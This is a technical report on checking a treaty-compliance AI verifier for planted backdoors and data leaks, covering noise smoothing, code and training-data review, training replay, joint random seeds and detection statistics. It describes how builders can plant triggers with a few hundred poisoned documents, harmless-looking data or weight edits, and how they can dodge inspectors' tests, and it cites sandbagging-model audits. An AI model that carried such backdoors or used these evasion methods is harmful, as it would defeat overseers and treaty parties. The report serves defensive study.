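Human experts have tried for years to break these assumptions without success, but that record is now less reassuring. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The two states should therefore recheck the assumptions whenever they renew the verifier.

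### Disarming a backdoor with noise

An inspector may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds different random noise to several copies of each input, runs the model on all of them, and averages the answers. If two inputs differ by much less than the amount of noise, their averaged answers will be nearly the same, however maliciously the maker designed the model. A small secret change to an input can then no longer turn "not compliant" into "compliant".

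Accuracy falls as the noise increases. The averaged model stays accurate only if similar inputs usually have the same correct answer. This condition fails near a sharp treaty limit, because a run of 0.99 × 10^25 operations is legal and one of 1.01 × 10^25 is not. The inspector can measure the drop in accuracy on its own test logs before agreeing to a noise level.

The noise must also exceed what the backdoor was built to withstand. A maker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that responds to a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that a damaged trigger still works. Defeating such a backdoor could take so much noise that the model becomes useless on honest inputs.

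A simple program could add the noise to a text log by blanking out random tokens. Suppose it blanks 20% of the tokens in each copy of the log, and the trigger is an odd file name six tokens long. The file name survives intact in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the copies. If the verifier reads 100 copies and the majority verdict counts, the trigger will almost certainly fail. At ten seconds per copy, this takes about 17 minutes on one machine.

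But the host could write the file name in 20 places, and at least one instance would survive intact in 99.8% of the copies. To bring that share below 5%, the program would have to blank about 63% of the tokens, which might leave too little for the verifier to detect a violation. A trigger that runs through the whole log, such as four-space indentation, could survive even more blanking.

The inspector can make preparation harder by keeping the type and amount of noise secret until the host has committed to the weights and logs with cryptographic hashes. Choosing both at random for each inspection would prevent the host from predicting them from earlier inspections. The host could still prepare for the heaviest noise that leaves the verifier usable, because it can estimate that level as well as the inspector can.

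Adding noise to the inputs does not protect against the backdoor in Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks. The backdoor's secret pattern works on every input, including noisy ones, so adding the same noise to a compliant record and its violating partner leaves them as hard for the model to tell apart as before. Averaging over the noise makes a model less sensitive to small differences, so it does not help against a backdoor that makes the model insensitive to a large one.

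## Reviewing the code, training data and random numbers

Source-and-data review examines how the builder made the verifier. Even if no test can find a backdoor in the finished weights, the training materials and records may contain evidence of it, provided the builder hands over the real ones.

| Item | What a reviewer might find in it |
|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | A rule that changes the verdict when a certain file name appears, or a hidden store of data from earlier inspections |
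| Architecture, the layout of the model's layers and the operations between them | An extra branch that looks for a trigger |
| Training code | A step that adds undeclared examples or alters the weights after training |
| Training data | Logs with the wrong verdict, or an odd string that keeps recurring |
| Settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights | Far more passes over one part of the data than over the rest |
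| Random numbers | Starting weights that did not come from the agreed source |
| Checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training | A change between two copies that the declared data cannot explain |

### Code and architecture

Reese and colleagues think tampering with a model's architecture is easier to discover than tampering with its weights. Most models follow well-known published designs, so a reviewer can compare the builder's version with the published one and ask the builder to justify any difference. TrojAI left this kind of tampering out of its contests, so the programme did not measure how often reviewers find it.

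Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested code review with 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students. They received the files that define two models for images and text, each in a clean version and a version with a backdoor. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of the file. It checked the input for a trigger word and, if the word was there, shifted the model's internal activity toward the attacker's goal. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most participants preferred the tampered version of both files. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the other.

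A treaty inspector would have weeks instead of 20 minutes and could run a program that lists every line that differs from the published version. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on reading the code than against the comparison Reese and colleagues recommend.

Not running the builder's code at all would be safer still. If the agreement requires a published architecture, the two states can load the builder's weights into code that both have checked. Any extra branch in the builder's version then has no effect.

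### Looking for planted examples

A builder can also plant a backdoor by including training examples that link the trigger to a false verdict. The crudest examples would be logs that contain both a violation and a trigger, such as an odd file name, but are labelled "compliant". The inspector could find these by working out the right verdict for every log and comparing it with the label.

A more careful builder would leave the labels correct. When TrojAI's organisers planted backdoors in programs that detect malware, they added the trigger only to harmless files already labelled "harmless". The programs learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. Similarly, a builder could put the odd file name into hundreds of logs that really are compliant. A reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, and would have to notice the file name itself.

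Lamerton and Roger tested how well an AI monitor finds planted examples. They mixed ordinary conversations with the ones that taught their models a secret loyalty, drew 100 at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
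|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33% as the share of planted conversations fell. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But in each sample the monitor also gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations, so it would probably flag about two in every 100 in a clean dataset. It seems to have given that rating to only a third to a half of the planted conversations. These encouraged people toward violence, so they were fairly conspicuous, and an odd file name in a compliant log would be much easier to miss.

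### How few examples a backdoor needs

The planted share could be far below 3%. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest models' training data. Success depended on the number of planted documents, and their share of the data made little difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models.

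Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Lamerton and Roger needed about 900 examples for a fixed response to a fixed sentence, and tens of thousands for the secret loyalty. A false "compliant" is a very simple output, so a builder might need only a few hundred examples to train it.

Suppose that a builder hides 250 planted documents among 10 million, and that the inspector reads a random sample of 100,000, or 1% of the total. On average, the sample contains 2.5 planted documents. The probability that it contains at least one is

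1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

For a 99% chance, the inspector would need a sample of about 183,000.

But reviewers still have to recognise a planted document when they read it. If they recognise half of the planted documents they read, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 100,000 falls to 71%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 22%.

The table shows how long the reading would take. It assumes that each document has 1,680 tokens, the average length of the planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. It also assumes that a person reads 250 words a minute for 1,750 hours a year and that one machine processes 10,000 tokens a second. The last row covers a smaller set of long training logs, which is closer to what a builder might use to turn an existing model into a verifier.

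| Material | People | One AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 100,000 documents | 8,400 hours, or about 5 working years | 4.7 hours |
| All 10 million documents | 840,000 hours, or 480 working years | 19 days |
| 10,000 logs of 100,000 tokens each | 50,000 hours, or 29 working years | 28 hours |

An AI reviewer can read everything, so the inspector does not need to sample, but false alarms become the difficulty. A monitor that flags 2% of ordinary documents would flag about 200,000 of the 10 million, and at most 250 of the flagged documents would be real finds. People would need almost ten working years to read all the flagged documents.

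Simple programs can help find a trigger that is a fixed string. In one test in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a filter that compared word counts with those in a reference dataset caught every example containing an odd trigger word, with no false alarms. An inspector could also search for strings that recur in compliant logs but never appear in the others. A trigger such as four-space indentation would be harder to find this way, because it is common in honest code.

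### Data that looks harmless

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when nothing in it looks suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) repeats a 2025 experiment on this effect. Researchers tell a language model that it loves a certain animal, then have it write lists of numbers. A program discards any list containing anything but numbers. A second model, trained on the remaining lists, can pick up the same preference without reading the animal's name. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

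*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more kinds of training data, though unevenly. Models trained on summaries picked up a preference for whales almost every time, but never one for giraffes. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found the effect in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing which examples most influenced a model is not a reliable way to remove such traits.

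In early experiments, the effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different developers, but Draganov and colleagues later produced it between a Google model and an OpenAI model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 to answer some 52,000 everyday requests briefly, and secretly told it to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers looked innocent, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on these answers. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

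| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Data filtered by an AI that knew of the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The word-count and AI filters never flagged more than 6% of the planted examples, about the same as their rate for clean examples. This was true even when the researchers told the AI filter exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion.

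Unlike the 250-document backdoor, this method has the weakness that its success depended on the planted share of the data, so 2,000 planted examples in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. In the version with a trigger, half the data was planted. On present evidence, a builder can plant either a few hundred examples with a visible oddity or examples without one that make up a large share of the data.

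A builder could easily control a large share of a verifier's training data. Real logs are secret, so a language model would probably write most of the training logs, and the builder would choose the model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. The two states could also each write half of the logs, though half the data was enough to plant the trigger in Draganov and colleagues' experiment. Simple programs that fill in templates would avoid the problem, but their logs would be less realistic. Nobody has shown that harmless-looking data can teach a model to approve treaty violations, and the experiments mostly concern likes and dislikes.

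### Linking the data to the weights

Even a perfect review of the training data proves nothing about the verifier unless the verifier was trained on that data. A builder could hand over 10 million clean documents and a model trained on different ones. A fingerprint of the dataset would show that nobody had changed it since the builder declared it, but not that the builder had trained the model on it.

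The builder could also train honestly and alter the weights afterward. Reese and colleagues describe a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 ordinary examples and 15 matching ones containing a trigger. In models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, the trigger often worked almost every time. None of those examples would appear in the declared training data.

An inspector can repeat the training and compare the weights, but runs on different machines rarely match exactly, even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences accumulate over a training run.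 An inspector who accepts weights that are merely close could miss a backdoor, since a few planted examples may change the weights very little.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *OPEN-1B*. They work at Gensyn, a company that writes software for repeating calculations exactly. Their software fixes the order of every addition and calculates each random number from a starting value, called a seed, and the number's position in the sequence. The seed also determines the order of the training data. Anyone can therefore repeat a training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result.

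They used this software to train a model with 1.6 billion weights, and published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. One machine can't repeat the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The fixed order makes the calculations slower. Its main advantage for a treaty is that neither state would have to trust the other's hardware. The software does not yet support Chinese AI chips, but Chinese inspectors could use ordinary processors.

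### Replaying the training

An inspector can sometimes check a training run by repeating only part of it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for fine-tuning. The builder records a fingerprint of every training step and regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume, including the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. When training ends, the builder commits to the whole record. The inspector then picks steps at random, loads the checkpoint before each one, and repeats the training from there. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got identical results every time. Keeping the records adds some work to the training.

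Random checks are much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single false step. In a run of 200 steps, checking ten catches one false step 5% of the time and ten false steps 41% of the time. If a builder secretly plants 250 documents in a run of 10,000 steps, each in a different step, replaying about 120 random steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the builder packs them into eight steps, the inspector has to replay about 3,100 for the same chance. Souly and colleagues found, though, that a backdoor needs more planted documents when each step contains many of them. But editing the weights directly takes only one false step, so the inspector would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

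Xia and colleagues tried to save work by checking suspicious steps first, such as those with a sudden change in the model's error. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheater changed a training setting. When the cheater skipped steps, which left few visible signs, the audit took 38% longer than one that picked steps evenly. A state would presumably cheat in a way that looks ordinary, so for a verifier it would be better to replay the whole fine-tuning run, which takes about as much computing as the original.

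Replay shows that the weights came from the declared data, but not that the data is clean, so the inspector also needs to check the data itself. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave harmful data that the builder has declared out of scope.

### If the builder wants to keep the data secret

Replay requires the inspector to have the data and the intermediate weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on monitoring large training runs in general, considers repeating a whole run unworkable, partly because the developer would probably refuse to reveal the data and weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats retraining as the definitive test of a suspicious segment, but one that takes too much computation to use on more than a few segments. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust, which they expect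 would verify practically everything about the run. These objections are weaker for a treaty verifier, because the two states can agree from the start to train it on material that both may see.

Zero-knowledge proofs could show that training followed the declared steps without revealing the data. The survey *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives an example for a small network that reads handwritten digits, in which a calculation took 1.5 seconds and proving it took 16.7. Another system needed less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights, but a verifier with 70 billion weights would be 7,000 times larger. In one set of audits, each audit cost between $108 and $8,456. Balan and colleagues found no system that connected every stage from raw data to final answer. These proofs also aren't enough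 for the inspector on their own, because someone still has to read the hidden data to find planted examples.

### Choosing random numbers and retraining together

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. Because a builder can plant some backdoors by rigging only these numbers, the two states should make sure that neither controls them. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The party checking the model can supply the numbers, the builder can prove that it drew them fairly, or several parties can generate them together. Generating them together suits two states that distrust each other and takes almost no effort.

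Each state secretly picks a long string of random bits and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the states reveal their strings and check them against the hashes. They then compare the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one state picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as either state picked its string at random, because the hashes prevent each state from changing its string after seeing the other's. A fixed formula then uses the result as a seed to generate all the random numbers the training needs.

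The states should commit to the code, data and settings before they generate the seed, or a builder could adjust them to suit the seed. The state that reveals its string second learns the seed first, and could refuse to continue if it dislikes the seed. The agreement should treat a refusal as a breach, or that state could keep restarting until it got a seed it wanted.

With a joint seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic, the states would not need to audit the builder's training run. They could agree on the inputs, each train the verifier on its own computers, and compare fingerprints of the resulting weights. If the fingerprints match, both know that the weights came from the agreed inputs, even if neither trusts the other's computers.

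This would at least double the computing time, and the slower arithmetic would add more. It would also give the host a full copy of the verifier to practise cheating on. The inputs may still be unsafe, because one side may have slipped something into the data without the other noticing. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such checks work best when the training method is standard. If one side contributes most of the expertise, the other has to judge design choices it may not fully understand.

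Fine-tuning a published model twice is affordable, but the joint run doesn't show how the developer trained that starting model. Many leading open models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, come without their full training data. Donaghy and colleagues name several that include it, such as OLMo and Apertus, but note that nobody can repeat their training exactly. Donaghy and colleagues' own model can be checked step by step, but with 1.6 billion weights it is probably too small to judge complicated training logs. For now, the states would have to choose between a capable verifier whose training they can only partly check and a much weaker one that they can check fully.

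### What the host learns about leakage

If the inspector built the verifier, the host can use the same review to look for leaks. Code review is the most useful part, because there is no good reason for a verifier to store data between inspections, open a second output channel or delay its answer under certain conditions.

In the training data, the host would look for examples that link its methods to a particular output, such as logs that mention one technique and are always labelled "not compliant". Researchers have not measured how often reviewers would find such examples, and their experiments planted gibberish, changes of language, preferences and loyalties. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a model a complex way to smuggle out data. Learning to leak a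 secret through verdicts probably takes more training than learning to approve a log with an odd file name, because the verifier has to pick out the secret and encode it.

If the review shows that the weights came only from the declared data, and that data contains none of the host's real logs, the weights cannot have memorised secrets from those logs. The host can then let the inspector take a copy home without having to rely on tests for memorised text, which give much weaker assurance. This is a strong reason to train the verifier entirely on invented or declassified logs.

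An inspector that built the verifier may refuse to hand over the training data, because the examples would show the host which methods of cheating the verifier can recognise. As a compromise, the host's AI reviewer could read the data inside a sealed machine and report only how many examples it found suspicious. The host would then know whether to object, but would need the inspector's cooperation to find out why those examples looked suspicious.

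## A worked inspection plan with hours, tools and remaining doubt

Suppose the host built the verifier by fine-tuning a published 70-billion-weight language model on 10,000 invented training logs. The verifier returns one of 16 agreed outcomes and writes an explanation that stays sealed on the host's site. Each state assigns four people to inspect the verifier. None of the host's four worked on it, so they have no stake in defending it.

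The best available guide to the hours is the UK sandbagging game, whose auditing team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 60 hours per person for a team of four. In this plan, each side spends 240 person-hours on a single model. Taylor and colleagues counted hours from when the team received the models, so their figure excludes time spent preparing methods.

### Preparation and staff

The inspector's preparation takes longer than the inspection. The inspector's engineers spend half an hour designing each of 300 different violations, or 150 hours in total, and a language model turns each design into ten logs. The engineers also train practice verifiers, half of them with backdoors, to find out how often their tests work. If training on a token takes three times as long as reading it, one practice verifier takes about 83 hours on a machine that reads 10,000 tokens per second. Training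 200 of them would take 20 machines about five weeks.

Practice also helps a team decide which tools to trust. In the UK game, deception probes gave clearly raised scores on Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, so it missed Cedar at first.

The inspector needs an engineer who has managed large training runs and knows how someone might hide one, a specialist in fine-tuning, a researcher who studies models' internal activity, and a security engineer. The host needs a machine-learning engineer, an official who knows which facts in the logs are secret, and two security engineers, one of whom knows how messages can be hidden in digital signatures.

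### The order of work

| Step | Host's person-hours | Inspector's person-hours | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record fingerprints, agree on thresholds | 16 | 16 | Under 1 |
| 2. Check the program that limits the output | 80 | 8 | Under 1 |
| 3. Review code and data, replay the training | 56 | 60 | 111 |
| 4. Query the verifier | 40 | 48 | 22 |
| 5. Examine weights and internal activity | 16 | 60 | 33 |
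| 6. Retrain copies | 8 | 24 | 23 |
| 7. Test the installed machine and decide | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | About 190 |

Only the 240-hour total comes from a real exercise. The split between steps is an assumption, as are the machine times, which depend on logs of 100,000 tokens and the reading speed above. At six hours a day, 60 hours of work takes ten working days. The machine work would take eight days on one machine or two days on four, so people's time is the tighter limit.

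**Step 1.** Both sides record fingerprints of the weights, code, prompt and training data. The inspector hands over a hash of its test logs, and the two sides write down which results on each test will count as an alarm.

**Step 2.** The host checks that only the 16 outcomes can leave the machine, that they leave at a fixed time, and that nothing remains in memory afterward. This step gets a third of the host's hours because it limits any leak, whatever the weights contain. The inspector checks that the program doesn't swap verdicts.

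In step 3, the inspector compares the code with the published version, has an AI model read all 10,000 logs, and repeats the fine-tuning. The host looks for real logs among the invented ones, and must finish before the inspector takes the weights home, in case the verifier has memorised any real logs.

**Step 4.** The inspector runs the verifier on 3,000 logs with violations and 3,000 without, and adds any odd strings found in the training data. The host runs it on 1,000 pairs of logs that differ only in a planted secret.

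In step 5, the inspector works at home to search for strings that flip the verdict, train probes, and compare the weights with those of the published model. On site, the host checks whether planted secrets change the probability of each outcome.

**Step 6.** Retraining comes after querying because the inspector first has to know which violations the verifier misses. The inspector trains copies of the verifier on up to six kinds of missed violation, then does the same with a model it trusts. If the verifier misses almost nothing, the inspector should spend these hours on the trigger search instead. The team in the UK game ran out of time for retraining, so the plan reserves hours for it.

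**Step 7.** Both sides check the fingerprints again and run 300 logs the inspector held back. Each side also repeats a random sample of the other's tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest this kind of partial repetition to confirm evaluations a party has run on its own model.

This inspection is short by the standards of company audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. The highest, meant for uses such as checking cooperation between the United States and China, requires continuous access and several independent teams, and was not yet feasible in January 2026. Even the lowest, which covers little beyond a single system and cannot detect intentional concealment, typically takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Two hostile states should therefore treat 240 hours as a minimum.

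### What a clean result shows at each level

The times below combine both sides' hours.

| Access | Time | Tools | Clean result on leakage | Clean result on rubber-stamping | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box querying | 88 person-hours, 22 machine-hours | Test logs, scoring program | Planted secrets did not affect the output in the pairs tried | Verifier misses less than about 0.2% of violations like those tested | Any trigger absent from the logs |
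| Fine-tuning access | 32 person-hours, 23 machine-hours | Worked examples, a trusted model | Almost nothing | Verifier is probably not hiding an ability to spot the violations tried | Backdoors that stay dormant in tests |
| White-box inspection | 76 person-hours, 33 machine-hours | Trigger search, probes, clean verifiers for comparison | No sign that planted secrets influence the verdict | The search found no short string that flips verdicts | Long, unreliable or unusual triggers |
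| Source-and-data review | 116 person-hours, 111 machine-hours | Code comparison, AI reader, replay software | Verifier has no hidden output channel in its code and has memorised no real logs from fine-tuning | Weights came from the declared data, which has no obvious planted examples | Harmless-looking data, faults in the published model |

The limit for querying is 0.2% rather than 0.1% because ten logs made from one design are not fully independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 logs count as about 1,580 independent tests.

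### Turning a clean result into remaining doubt

How much a clean result should reassure the inspector depends on how likely the test was to catch a backdoor. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the test, and *s* the detection rate, the share of backdoored verifiers that the test catches. If the test never raises a false alarm, it passes all the clean verifiers, a share of 1 − *p*, and the backdoored ones it misses, a share of *p*(1 − *s*). These add up to 1 − *ps*, so the remaining doubt is

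*d* = *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*)

For example, if 100 out of 1,000 verifiers have a backdoor, a test with a 58% detection rate catches 58 of them. It passes the other 42 along with the 900 clean ones, so the doubt about a verifier that passes falls from 10% to 42 in 942, or about 4.5%. If the detection rate is 0%, the doubt stays at 10%. Lamerton and Roger measured a 0% rate when they used fixed questions without knowing whom a model secretly favoured.

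The 58% is the average success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues report rates of 87% and 83% on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, depending on how the models had been trained not to confess. The rate on models that had learned from conversations must therefore have been about 31%. If the prior probability of a hidden behaviour is 10%, an inspection that finds nothing lowers it to 1.5% at an 87% detection rate, but only to 7.1% at 31%. A host with something to hide would choose the training method that is harder to detect.

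No test gives a value for *p*, so each state has to estimate it from the builder's motive, skill and opportunity. A verifier that both states trained from the same agreed inputs should start with a lower *p* than one the host trained alone.

### Why detection rates may be too high

A host can test its backdoor before handing over the verifier. If a published tool catches 58% of backdoors, the host could build ten backdoored versions, run the tool on each, and submit one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.58¹⁰, or 99.6%, so the tool would almost never catch this host. The inspector should therefore keep some of its tools, or at least their settings, secret.

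Small changes in how someone plants a backdoor can also defeat a test. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a program that compares a fine-tuned model with its original and produces a one-page list of the words that the changed weights affect most. A language model reads the list and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose, then flags anything suspicious. The backdoor made small models write code that contacted the wrong internet address. The method caught 40 of 47 backdoored models when fine-tuning had changed all the main weights, but none of the 48 fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter.

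Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew it. The method would probably do worse on a treaty verifier, because a backdoor that changes "not compliant" to "compliant" adds no unusual word that would appear on the page.

Researchers often choose test models in which the hidden behaviour is easy to see. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its retraining method worked on all seven AuditBench models it used. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Even for models like these, seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true success rate as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

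Detection also varies with the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a search that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The search found triggers in 10 of 142 attempts on one model and in none of 200 on another. The team's skill matters too. Reese and colleagues report that three TrojAI teams, each running its own version of trigger inversion on the same image classifiers, scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5.

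An inspector can allow for all this by lowering *s*. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the host has already hidden its backdoor from the test, it would halve a 58% detection rate to 29%. A clean result would then leave a doubt of 7.3%.

### Combining results

The miss rates of several tests can be multiplied only if the tests are independent. Two independent tests that each miss 42% of backdoors would together miss 17.6%, which would reduce a 10% doubt to 1.9%. If both tests miss the same backdoors, the second adds nothing and the doubt stays at the 4.5% left by the first.

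A treaty verifier is probably closer to the second case. If no test log contains the trigger, querying with those logs will miss it, and so will any probe or retraining that uses them.

In nine TrojAI rounds, the average correlation between different detectors' suspicion scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly. Some of this agreement is harmless, since accurate detectors agree when both are right, but Reese and colleagues suspect that the detectors also made similar errors. Combined detectors, tested on a second set of withheld models, beat the best single detector in only five of the nine rounds.

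An extra tool can even make some hidden behaviours less likely to be found. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI agent summaries of audits by Petri, the automated auditing tool. With the summaries, the agent found one hidden behaviour, giving in to users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it relied too much on the summaries.

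The inspector should instead run the whole plan on its practice verifiers and count how many backdoors escape every test. If 40 out of 100 do, *s* for the whole plan is 60%, however well each test performs on its own. The inspector should use a lower *s* for a host that hides backdoors better than the inspector's own engineers do.

### Allowing for false alarms

If a test flags a share *f* of clean verifiers, the doubt after a clean result is

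*p*(1 − *s*)/[*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

and the probability of a backdoor after an alarm is

*ps*/[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Bulut's method caught 85% of the backdoors in fully fine-tuned models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). If the prior probability of a backdoor were 10%, a clean result would lower it to 1.7% and an alarm would raise it to 81%. If the prior were 1%, an alarm would raise it to only 28%.

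A detector's false-alarm rate can also depend on how the builder trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. Without that adjustment, an alarm would raise a 10% prior chance of a backdoor to only 25%, even if the detector caught every backdoor.

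A false alarm becomes more likely as the inspector runs more tests. If each of 20 independent tests flags 5% of clean verifiers, a clean verifier has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. A rule that rejected any verifier after a single alarm would therefore reject most clean ones.

### Four decisions

MacArthur and colleagues write that a host needs total confidence in its certification, while the other side needs "appropriate" confidence in its authentication. For a verifier, the host can get close to total confidence only in the program that limits the output. The inspector must decide how much doubt it can accept.

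Whether to accept the verifier depends on how bad each mistake would be. If using a backdoored verifier would be 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the inspector should accept when the remaining chance of a backdoor is below 1/21, or 4.8%. With a 10% prior, a 58% detection rate just meets this limit, but the lowered rate of 29% does not. If using a backdoored verifier would be 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%, and the tests would have to catch 91% of backdoors. The average detection rate on AuditBench's hardest models was 22%.

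Both sides should accept the verifier if the fingerprints match, the error rates are within the agreed limits, someone has explained every alarm, and the remaining doubt is below the inspector's limit.

**Accept with a narrower output.** This option suits a small leak that the host can block without changing the model. For example, a planted secret might sometimes change which kind of violation the verifier reports, but never whether it reports one. The two sides could cut the 16 possible outcomes to two, which would lower the maximum leak through the verdicts over 200 inspections from 800 bits to 200. The inspector would lose a clue about what to investigate. It should never accept a narrower output as a remedy for suspected rubber-stamping.

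**Retraining and inspecting again** is the right response to a fault that looks accidental. For example, the verifier might miss one kind of violation that the trusted model also finds hard, or a common word might flip both its verdict and those of clean practice verifiers. Only the review of unchanged code carries over, so the second inspection takes nearly as long as the first.

The inspector should reject the verifier if replaying the training gives different weights that no one can explain, or if the code contains an undeclared branch. The inspector should also reject it if a string flips its verdict but has no effect on clean verifiers, or if a few examples produce a large improvement that the trusted model doesn't show. The host should reject a verifier whose two-way verdict still depends on the host's secrets. Refusing access also counts against the side that refuses. *Frontier AI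 Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

### Using a false alarm to delay

Because a clean verifier will probably fail some test, either side can cite a failure when it wants to raise an alarm. A host that is breaking the agreement gains time if it reports a leak and demands another round of retraining, since no verifier reads its logs in the meantime. An inspector could claim to have found a backdoor to ask for more data or keep its engineers on site.

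Even honest inspectors respond to incentives. To win the UK game outright, the auditing team had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its suspicions for this reason.

The thresholds from step 1 make it harder to invent an alarm afterward. The side that raises an alarm should also have to give the other side, within a fixed time such as five working days, a test it can repeat on its own copy. In the UK game, a referee scored how clearly the evidence supported each accusation. The states could appoint a neutral expert to do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends quick, independent mediation of access disputes so that they don't delay the audit.

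The states can also make delay less useful. While they argue, the host could keep recording its training logs, give the inspector the logs' fingerprints, and store the logs under joint seal. The verifier they finally accept would then read all the logs. A host could still finish a forbidden training run during the delay, but if it had logged the run honestly, the evidence would be in the sealed logs.
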